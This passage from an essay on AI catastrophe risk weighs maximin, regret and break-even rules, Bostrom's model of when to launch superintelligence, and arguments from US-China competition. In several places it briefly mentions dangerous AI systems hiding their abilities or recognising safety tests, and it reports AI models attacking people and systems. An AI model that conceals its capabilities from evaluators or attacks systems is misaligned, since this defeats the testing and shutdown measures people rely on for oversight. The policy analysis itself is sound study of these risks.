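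These precedents make each step believable, but they leave the odds very uncertain. Suppose someone puts the chance of superintelligence at 50% to 90%, the chance that it would then have dangerous aims at 5% to 50%, and the chance that such a system would cause extinction at 5% to 50%. Multiplying these gives a chance of extinction between 0.125% and 22.5%, a 180-fold range.

Expert opinion does not narrow the range much, and the experts surveyed were also guessing. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave extinction, or something equally bad, at least a 10% chance. In a late 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded, so the majority was narrow at best.

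His argument also contains a tension. If an estimate of 10% is reliable enough to act on, maximin is unnecessary, because an ordinary comparison of expected losses would already justify large sacrifices. If it isn't, it is poor evidence that the danger is substantial. His best answer would be that the estimates are good enough to show that the danger is realistic but too imprecise to determine how much society should give up to avoid it.

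Some economists deny that we ever lack probabilities. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. Those choices don't show that the dogs know the odds, and regulators who make decisions about AI may not know them either.

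Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates this loose cannot determine how strict a law should be. But an unreliable estimate of 10% is no evidence that the true figure is close to zero, and a government that leaves AI alone is also betting on the odds. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, discusses how to choose when advisers disagree. Suppose one adviser says your house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another says 1 in 1,000. You think the first is probably right and give her 60% of your confidence. Insurance against a total loss costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. Its expected value is

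(0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001) × $500,000 = $230

You should buy it even though you believe the adviser who thinks it is a waste of money. A legislator who thinks the sceptics are probably right about AI could support some precautions for the same reason. But the example still requires each adviser to give a number, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object that neither number means anything when the event has never happened.

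### The gains given up

For AI, the hardest condition to meet is that people must care very little about the gains they give up. When Sunstein returned to Knightian uncertainty in 2024, he wrote that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

The condition also makes the rule less useful than it looks. People would pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe even without the rule. Disputes arise when the precaution is expensive, and then people do care about what they would lose, so the condition is not met.

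The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently. He takes caring little about the gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. This is persuasive when the gains are money or convenience, but less so when they include cures, because patients who might have lived would lose their lives.

How much people give up also depends on the regulation. A law requiring large developers to publish a safety plan easily meets the condition, because publishing one costs them very little. But maximin gives no reason to pass such a law, because it compares only the worst outcomes. A safety plan may make extinction less likely, but extinction remains possible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without the law.

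Tokson called SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. Maximin, strictly applied, does not support that verdict, since nobody claimed that safety plans and audits would rule out catastrophe. In practice he relies on a looser rule, that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. This rule is more sensible than maximin, but it depends on probabilities, so a critic can ask how much the regulation reduces the risk and what is given up in return. Maximin supports only measures that would make extinction impossible, such as a permanent worldwide ban on the most advanced systems, and these forgo the most benefits.

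A society that always followed maximin could also run out of money. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and many other dangers that are very bad but not catastrophic and have known probabilities, some as high as 90%. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the dangers that will almost certainly happen.

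### Comparing the payoffs

Sunstein proposes that regulators instead ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

In his example, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, while another has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first option because its worst outcome is better. This is a poor choice if the difference between the worst outcomes hardly matters and the difference between the best outcomes is large, but maximin is much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is the difference between life and death.

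The next table applies the example to a choice between restricting AI and allowing it. Restricting AI always has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, so only the payoffs from allowing it vary. For simplicity, each option has its best outcome if AI is safe and its worst if AI is dangerous.

| Allowing AI: best and worst outcome | Gain forgone by restricting | Extra loss risked by allowing | Maximin | Minimax regret | Break-even chance that AI is dangerous |
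| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 and −6 | 5 | 1 | Restrict | Allow | 83% |
| 15 and −600 | 5 | 595 | Restrict | Restrict | 0.8% |
| 1,000 and −6 | 990 | 1 | Restrict | Allow | 99.9% |
| 1,000 and −600 | 990 | 595 | Restrict | Allow | 62% |

Minimax regret is another rule that requires no probabilities. Regret is how much better people could have done if they had known what would happen, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the top row, restricting AI risks a regret of 5, while allowing it risks a regret of only 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer this rule for precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that precaution means avoiding bad outcomes, especially the worst ones, so maximin captures it better.

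Minimax regret also has a weakness. With two options and two possible states of the world, it always gives the same answer as assuming each state has a 50% chance. Sunstein rejects that assumption as arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the odds have no reason to think they are even.

The last column of the table avoids this assumption. It gives the chance of danger above which restricting has the better expected result:

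break-even chance = gain forgone ÷ (gain forgone + extra loss)

To use this figure, regulators only need to know whether the probability is above or below it. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when uncertainty is bounded, meaning that people can put limits on a probability but cannot say where it lies between them.

The bottom row, with huge gains if things go well and a disaster if they do not, is closest to what many AI researchers expect. In that row, whether restricting is better depends on how bad the disaster would be. If the worst outcome is −1,000,000 instead of −600, the break-even chance falls from 62% to about 0.1%. The whole range in the earlier illustration, 0.125% to 22.5%, is above that, so restricting would be better throughout. If the worst outcome is −6,000, the break-even chance is 14%, which falls inside the range, so the calculation does not settle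 whether to restrict.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) develops the position that a society can give the worst case extra weight while still considering other outcomes. For instance, if people treated every chance of danger as twice as large as it is, the break-even chance in the second row would fall from 0.8% to 0.4%. This position avoids an old objection from economists that maximin suits only people with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks the objection fails when there really are no probabilities but has some force when people know the chance is small, say between 0.02% and 0.05%.

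Sunstein criticises maximin, but he ends the 2024 article in favour of caution. He thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He accepts that society might end up with too many precautions as a result.

That remark is hard to reconcile with the extraordinary gains he describes earlier, unless the strong measures he has in mind stop well short of eliminating every worst case. He admits that no simple rule covers the hardest cases and that they require judgment.

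### Paying to keep a choice open

Regulators can take protective measures without giving up most of the gains by paying for the ability to act later. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares this to buying a financial option, which is the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price and lets people decide when they know more. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he thinks they should pay for the chance to prevent it later. He adds a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst cases.

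For AI, governments might pay for a register of large data centres, inspectors who can tell what is running in them, and an agreed procedure for shutting them down. None of this would stop anyone from developing AI today. Suppose these measures cost $10 billion and would let governments prevent a $50 trillion loss. They would be worth buying if there were more than a 0.02% chance that governments would need them and use them successfully.

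The option to shut down AI systems later is useful only if people see warning signs in time, agree on what the signs mean, and are willing to act even though businesses and hospitals may by then depend on those systems. If a dangerous system could hide its abilities, the first clear sign might come too late. In that case, it would be imprudent to wait and learn instead of restricting AI now.

Irreversibility is also an argument against restrictions. Lifting a ban on AI after ten years would not bring back the people who died during those years for lack of a treatment. The comparison with options favours restriction only if the losses from waiting are mostly recoverable or much smaller than the loss that waiting might prevent.

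### Catastrophes on both sides

We have assumed so far that the worst result of restricting AI is a modest loss. The philosopher Neil Manson challenged that kind of assumption in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). According to Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, his target was a version of the precautionary principle he called the catastrophe principle, which requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible.

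Manson compared this principle to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and unbelief might be punished forever. Critics reply that there might instead be a different god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. If mere possibilities count, then believing and not believing both carry a risk of hell.

Precautions can also risk catastrophe. Rendall describes an example from Manson in which cuts in carbon emissions could conceivably lead to a worldwide depression, the rise of militarist governments and a nuclear war. The catastrophe principle would then both require and forbid the cuts. This objection goes further than Sunstein's argument about arsenic, because it applies even to a rule that ignores every harm short of catastrophe.

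Opponents of a ban on advanced AI can describe similar chains of events. Without advanced AI, people might fail to stop a pandemic that kills everyone. States might go to war to enforce the ban, or a country that ignored it might build superintelligence with fewer safeguards. If any of these could end humanity, the worst outcome of banning AI is as bad as the worst outcome of allowing it, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either choice.

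Gardiner replies that only realistic dangers should count. This requires deciding how much evidence makes a danger realistic, a difficulty Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. A standard that is too low admits every fanciful story, while one that is too high excludes the uncertain dangers the principle was meant to address.

A reasonable standard does seem to exclude some of the scenarios in which an AI ban leads to extinction. No natural pandemic has come close to killing everyone, so one that did would probably have to be engineered, and AI could help people create it as well as stop it. A war over enforcement is easier to imagine, though much more would have to happen for it to cause extinction. The scenario in which a less careful rival builds superintelligence is the hardest to exclude. Anyone who thinks superintelligence might realistically cause extinction must think so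 whoever builds it, so the only further assumption needed is that a rival ignores the ban.

Another reply is to compare how severe the catastrophes are. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so extinction is worse. But strict maximin would then require preferring an almost certain nuclear war to the slightest realistic chance of extinction, which few people would accept. To avoid that conclusion, one has to ask how much worse extinction is and how likely each catastrophe is. Comparing severity does not help in the case of the rival, because both options risk the same catastrophe.

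Rendall has a better way to break the tie. Pascal's argument goes wrong because the stakes are infinite, and a tiny chance of an infinite loss counts as much as a large one. Extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so likelihood still matters. If both options could end in the same catastrophe, people may not need to know the probabilities, only which option is more likely to cause it. Cutting emissions and burning fossil fuels without limit might each ruin the planet, but scientists understand how greenhouse gases would do it, whereas the story about militarist governments relies on a series of guesses.

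The science of dangerous AI is much less developed than climate science, but there are worked-out arguments about how an AI system could come to act against people, and some models have done so on a small scale. These arguments and examples would be a fair reason to think that a ban would make extinction less likely if everyone obeyed it. But if only the careful developers obeyed, the ban might make extinction more likely, and the same concern about the worst case would be a reason to oppose it.

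## A pause on superintelligence and the people who would die waiting

If superintelligence could cure deadly diseases, banning it would lead to preventable deaths even if everyone obeyed the ban. The journalist Kelsey Piper took this objection seriously in *The Costs of Caution* (2023), a reply to someone who had asked supporters of an AI moratorium to think of the terminally ill. Roughly 150,000 people die every day, and Piper thought sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI might add the equivalent of hundreds of millions. A cure for cancer that would otherwise have arrived in 2200 might then take only years. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI might have been their best chance of living much longer. Piper still wanted developers to slow down, because the world could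 not recover from the worst mistakes.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, takes the opposite view. He gives priority to people alive today and thinks the danger of moving fast is low enough to accept.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned about human extinction for more than two decades, turned the dispute into a mathematical problem. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence. In February, Marginal Revolution shared the abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) with readers who already knew about the invisible graveyard.

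### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for severe heart disease, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small chance of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it goes well, the patient can expect many healthy years. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and without a great advance in medicine everyone else will eventually die too.

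The comparison to surgery correctly implies that refusing is also risky, and it is consistent with waiting, since a patient may hold out for a better surgeon. But patients decide for themselves, whereas whoever launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy children and people who had said no.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what anyone chooses. Bostrom does not claim that this view is correct, but in the online discussion of the paper he calls it a possible component of a more plausible view.

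### Where the 97% comes from

People alive today have on average about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would find ways to rejuvenate the body, lowering everyone's yearly chance of dying to about 0.07%, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007).

Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

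(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If medicine improved much less and people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be about 33%. It rises again, to 67%, if those 60 years are also twice as good as life today.

Bostrom admits that he picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He wanted to refute the claim that any substantial risk of extinction must shorten people's expected lives, and the calculation does refute it. He denies that it makes a 97% risk acceptable, because it leaves out too much. In particular, the only alternative it considers to launching now is never launching.

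### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Let *m*0 be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*1 the rate after a successful one, so that life expectancy afterwards is 1/*m*1. Let *P* be the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, and let safety work reduce *P* at a yearly rate *k*. Waiting one more year then has three effects on the average person, measured in years of life:

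- The chance of dying during the year is *m*0, and someone who dies misses a (1 − *P*) chance of a long life. The cost is *m*0(1 − *P*)/*m*1.
- The chance of a fatal launch falls by *kP*, which is worth *kP*/*m*1.
- The person gets one more year of ordinary life.

It is worth waiting as long as the gains are larger than the cost. They are equal when *kP*/*m*1 + 1 = *m*0(1 − *P*)/*m*1. Multiplying by *m*1 and solving for *P* gives the rule for when to launch:

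*P* = (*m*0 − *m*1) ÷ (*k* + *m*0)

With *m*0 = 1/40, *m*1 = 1/1,400 and *k* = 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19.4%. If the risk starts at 50%, another year of safety work gains about 70 years of life per person, plus the year itself, and loses only 17.5. At 19.4%, the gain and the loss are both about 28 years. Falling that far takes ln(0.50/0.194) ÷ 0.1, or about nine and a half years.

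Bostrom derives the same rule in an appendix by writing expected years of life as a function of the launch date and finding the maximum. His figures differ slightly because he takes 10% progress to mean that the risk falls by exactly a tenth each year, which makes *k* about 0.105. The best time to launch is then after 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6%.

The table shows how long the model says to wait for other starting risks and rates of progress.

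| Yearly fall in the risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| **10%** | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years for the top right entry, but a commenter who reran the model found this was a mistake. The longest waits come when the risk starts very high and safety work is slow but still useful. If safety work is very fast, it is soon done and the wait is short. If it is nearly useless, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, so launching immediately is optimal in the model even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

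The model overstates how many people would die in the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. The model uses a death rate of 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are fairly young and will not die for decades. With a rate of 0.75%, the best wait under the rule is almost 21 years instead of nine and a half, by which time the risk is about 6%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so on Bostrom's other assumptions the best wait is between those two figures.

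### Discounting and risk aversion

Many people care less about years in the distant future than about the next few. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch, compared with never launching, from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom adds discounting and two other refinements, one at a time. The next table shows one case, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

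| Version of the model | Wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Risk aversion added as well | 8.4 years | 21% |

Risk aversion matters because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom assumes that each extra year is worth a little less than the last. On his middle estimate, 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times as much. This makes people only slightly more cautious.

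Risk aversion has a far larger effect when the benefit is money. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any given year. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption makes people happier by the same amount (a relative risk aversion of 1), the society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming about 55 times richer at a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), it should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

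Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if the AI reduces mortality, because people who already have plenty of money still want to live longer. The case for gambling on superintelligence therefore depends mostly on what it would do for medicine and much less on how rich it would make everyone.

### A short pause, late in development

Bostrom doubts that safety research advances at a steady rate. Before anyone has built a superintelligent system, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have a superintelligent system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research. Progress slows after a while as they run out of easy problems.

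In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for about the first four months after the system is ready, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. A pause of 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half, and another five years would remove less than a quarter of what remained. If the system had taken five years to build, and the risk had fallen by 5% a year from 50% during that time, the best pause would be 1.3 years. With a starting risk of 80%, the best pause would be 2.2 years, and with 95% it would be five years.

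He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, people alive today would benefit if developers built the system sooner and spent some of the time saved on the pause. This assumes that building it faster does not make it more dangerous. A developer in a hurry might choose a design that is harder to control, and a burst of research at the end might not make up for that.

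The length of the best pause follows almost directly from the assumed timetable. Many of the pauses in Bostrom's results last exactly 1.3 years because he assumes fast progress stops then. If fast progress lasted five years, the best pause would often be longer. Nobody has studied a superintelligent system, so no evidence exists for either timetable.

Tests give developers a reason to change the length of the pause as they learn more. In another version of the model, the finished system's initial risk is unknown and could be anything from 1% to 99%. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. These tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

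In the model, testing always helps but does not always lengthen the pause. In the scenario with five years of building, it raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, good test results allow an earlier launch, and the pause falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 while the risk rises slightly. These results assume that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones, which might not be true if dangerous systems could recognize a test.

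### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, because the way a pause comes about may matter as much as its length. He considers three arrangements.

| Who pauses | Advantage | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leading developer, using up its lead | It needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up | The lead may be only a few months |
| One government | It can last longer | An exemption for national security may move the work into the military, and the pause may outlast its purpose |
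| Many governments, by treaty | It can cover military work and include inspections | Some countries may cheat, and strict enforcement may become oppressive or make the ban permanent |

If a pause came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly once developers resumed training larger models. A badly designed pause might also slow useful applications without slowing dangerous ones, or send the work to rivals who do not pause.

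One commenter replies that many of these are problems with failed pauses. Supporters are not asking for a pause that rivals ignore or that lets algorithms improve. The reply is fair, but a government cannot guarantee that its pause will work, so it has to estimate the chance that it will and what happens if it does not.

The fear of a permanent ban is more specific to Bostrom's argument. He suggests people might keep putting off the launch for the same reason a swimmer hesitates to get into cold water. Following his rule would prevent this, because the acceptable risk stays the same from year to year while the actual risk falls until it is low enough to launch. But the officials in charge would have to measure the risk and act on the result, and they would have the same motive for delay as a drug regulator.

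### People who do not exist yet

Counting future generations changes the answer greatly. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated how many people could live if humanity spread beyond Earth, and how many of those lives would be lost with each year of delay. The numbers were vast, but the universe will remain habitable for billions of years, so he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He noted that someone who cared only about existing people would have more reason to hurry.

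The rule for when to launch can be adapted to this older argument. If the goal is for humanity to survive, the deaths of individuals during the wait no longer determine the answer. What counts is *b*, the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first. The rule becomes

*P* = *b* ÷ (*k* + *b*)

If *b* is 0.1% and the other numbers are as before, people acting for the sake of humanity's future should wait 39 years, until the risk falls to about 1%. Given the same safety research, people acting for the sake of those alive now would be justified in launching at a 19% risk.

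Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with much of his thinking about AI, finds Bostrom's new paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom can disown the conclusion by saying he was only exploring one ethical view. He argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and that an analysis including future people may come too late. Bostrom replies that several of his earlier papers explored what follows from counting everyone who might ever live, and that he finds it useful to examine one view at a time.

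Other critics think that a view that gives no weight to future people is not worth examining. One imagines everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until they die. Under a strict person-affecting view, applied only to people's own well-being, nothing is wrong with this, yet nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replies that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people centuries from now, and leave later generations with their debts.

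A defender of faster AI adds that if each of more than 10^23 possible future people counts, the eight billion alive today hardly matter. They also cite survey research by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad.

Most people care more about their parents and children than about strangers in the year 3000, but they can still be willing to give up something for the future. A commenter tested how much this would matter by supposing that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Expected life falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. Bostrom's waits are therefore short because he gives future people no weight,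 and even modest concern for them justifies a long wait.

Häggström also doubts that ordinary people value their own future as the model says. He thinks the average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for the chance of living to 1,000. If that person cared only about living longer and would otherwise die at about 80, refusing would mean valuing roughly 920 extra years less than about five months of ordinary life. More likely, people also care about their families, about the world continuing, and about who gets to make the decision. The model includes almost none of this. Bostrom discusses love for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because young people who want their parents to live would favour an earlier launch and old people who worry about their grandchildren would favour a later one.

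### A trade in which 97% die

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his model could also be the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Applying this reading, a commenter imagined giving 3% of people a life expectancy of 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the simple model favours this trade just as it favours a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the trade to the gamble, because the survivors could have children, yet almost everybody would find the trade monstrous.

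Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that his later models include more of the relevant considerations. He also sees a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting technology advance, and notes that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. The commenter accepts the point about inequality but thinks the problem remains. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, launching at a risk of 32% is still optimal under the model, even though waiting a few decades would bring the risk close to zero.

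The distinction between killing and letting technology advance does not help much here. Launching a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone is an act by its developer, and most of the people at risk would have had no say in it. Concern about inequality is a better answer, because everyone would share the same fate if the launch failed. But a successful launch could also create inequality if only the rich could afford the new treatments. At a 20% risk of extinction, average life expectancy rises as long as more than about 0.7% of people get the 1,400 years, even if the other 99% face a one in five chance of death and gain nothing.

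Averages also hide a conflict between old and young. In the example that gave a wait of nine and a half years, someone with 10 years left should, by the same rule, want superintelligence almost immediately, even at a 50% risk, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. In Graham and Wiener's terms, an early launch is partly a risk transfer from the old and sick to the young and healthy.

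Bostrom thinks this favours speed, because a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should listen most to people who are old, ill or poor. The opposite conclusion follows if a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, since an early launch might deprive the young of the same chance. Bostrom rejects that idea because he thinks it confuses old age with the poor health that usually comes with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. These patients clearly wanted to go on living, but the researchers did not ask whether they would put younger people at risk to do so.

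### Medicine without superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban, deny that the sick must choose between superintelligence and death. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they list other ways to help them. Biomedical researchers can keep working on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with help from AI systems built for narrow tasks. Doctors could also preserve the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine will revive them.

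Bostrom agrees that medical progress would lower the risk of dying during the wait. If the death rate in the example fell by half, the best wait would rise from nine and a half years to almost 16. He also imagines people becoming confident that, within five years, medicine will cut age-related decline by 90%. They could then wait 50 years for a safe launch with no greater risk of dying than they now face in ten.

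A critic in the online discussion complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely any of this is, although he models safety research in great detail. Bostrom replies, also without numbers, that work on longevity has been slow and that very few people sign up for brain preservation, even though existing techniques might already be good enough. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so for now brain preservation is a reason to fund research, not a replacement for cures. Medical research is a more serious alternative, and its progress during a pause depends on how much AI speeds it up.

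AI's recent successes in mathematics are a poor guide to how fast it can improve medicine. People or computers can check a proof as soon as it is written, but doctors must wait to see what a drug does to patients. Bostrom himself expects AI systems just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

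Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with five years before human trials and seven in trials and review. If AI designed the drug in a day, patients would still wait seven years. Choosing better drug candidates might help more than designing them faster. If AI raised the share of drugs that succeed in human trials from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of candidates would yield three times as many new medicines, even if trials took just as long.

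Trials sometimes go much faster. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, and Americans outside the trials began receiving it that December. But the disease was spreading quickly, so researchers soon saw a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated participants. Researchers testing a drug against ageing would normally have to wait for participants to age. They could measure changes in the blood or organs instead, but they would first need to know that those changes predict a longer life.

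Superintelligence might face the same obstacle, though Bostrom's basic model assumes that the death rate falls on the day of launch. Adding a ten-year lag for trials reduces the value of a successful launch from about 1,400 years to about 1,100, but makes the best time to launch only about a month later. Each year of delay before launch still pushes the cures back by a year, so the same number of people die waiting, only later.

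Slow trials weaken his argument more if launching superintelligence earlier would not bring the cures forward. If the next medicines will come from drugs that existing AI has already helped to find, a launch in 2030 rather than 2035 may save very few people from the diseases those drugs treat. Supporters of speed can reply that a superintelligence might predict a drug's effects well enough to make human trials unnecessary. That may be possible, but doctors would have to trust the system's predictions, and they could hardly do so before somebody had shown that the system was safe.

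### The same people

Yudkowsky and Soares have a shorter answer to the objection that people would die if superintelligence were delayed. They write that this is true, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". A dying patient would gain nothing from a cure if the superintelligence that developed it also killed everyone.

This is true if disaster is almost certain, and Bostrom's model gives the same result. At a starting risk of 99%, the best choice in the model is to wait about 16 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and never to launch if it does not fall. At a risk of 20%, a launch would save the same patients four times out of five, so the reply no longer works. Bostrom and his opponents therefore disagree partly about ethics and partly about the odds, which nobody can state with confidence. His model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. Some readers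 worry that superintelligence could leave people alive in permanent servitude, and including that possibility would lower the acceptable risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Some would surely say yes, but one reader of Piper's essay, who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, still considered the risks too great. Häggström would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, much as the *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for strong public support. Bostrom replies that his analysis can inform the choice, whoever makes it. But no vote on superintelligence would give the losing side the right to refuse, which a patient has even when most other patients want the operation.

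## Competition between the United States and China and the claim that restraint helps less careful states

Even if most Americans voted to slow AI development, companies in other countries could carry on. Critics therefore object that restraint at home would help less careful rivals. American politicians who make this argument nearly always have China in mind.

In Graham and Wiener's terms, the danger from AI built at home is the target risk, and the danger from AI built by the rival is the countervailing risk. The argument has four premises:

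1. The rival is close enough behind to overtake a country that slows down.
2. The rival would not slow down too.
3. The rival is less careful.
4. The rival's lead would do more harm than restraint prevents.

### Who makes the argument

Vice President JD Vance put competition ahead of caution at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, telling other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He also warned them against working on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries", as Stancy reported in *'Deregulatory flavor'* (2025). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle.

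In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. It calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance. Ford (2025) notes in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats this dominance as a foundation of national security.

Some of the companies in the race later asked to slow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

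President Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge. The commentator Elliot Leavy made the same case in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

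Amodei accepts part of the argument that restraint helps less careful states. He writes that if careful developers build nothing, they may leave AI to authoritarian powers. Anthropic, which also has a commercial interest in limits on its Chinese competitors, holds that democracies must lead in developing AI. But Amodei concludes that the United States should use its advantage to gain time for safety, whereas Trump wants to keep the advantage intact.

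### When restraint stops paying

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. A home country and a rival are both trying to build superintelligence, and the one that arrives first determines the risk of catastrophe:

total risk = chance that home arrives first × risk if it does + chance that the rival arrives first × risk if it does

Initially, the home country has an 80% chance of arriving first and would run a 10% risk if it did, while its rival would run a 20% risk. The total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. The home country then adopts safety rules that cut its own risk to 5% but reduce its chance of arriving first to 60%. The total risk falls to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

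Restraint is still slightly better, even when the rival's chance of winning doubles. It stops being better if the home state's chance of arriving first falls below about 53%, the point at which the total returns to 12%.

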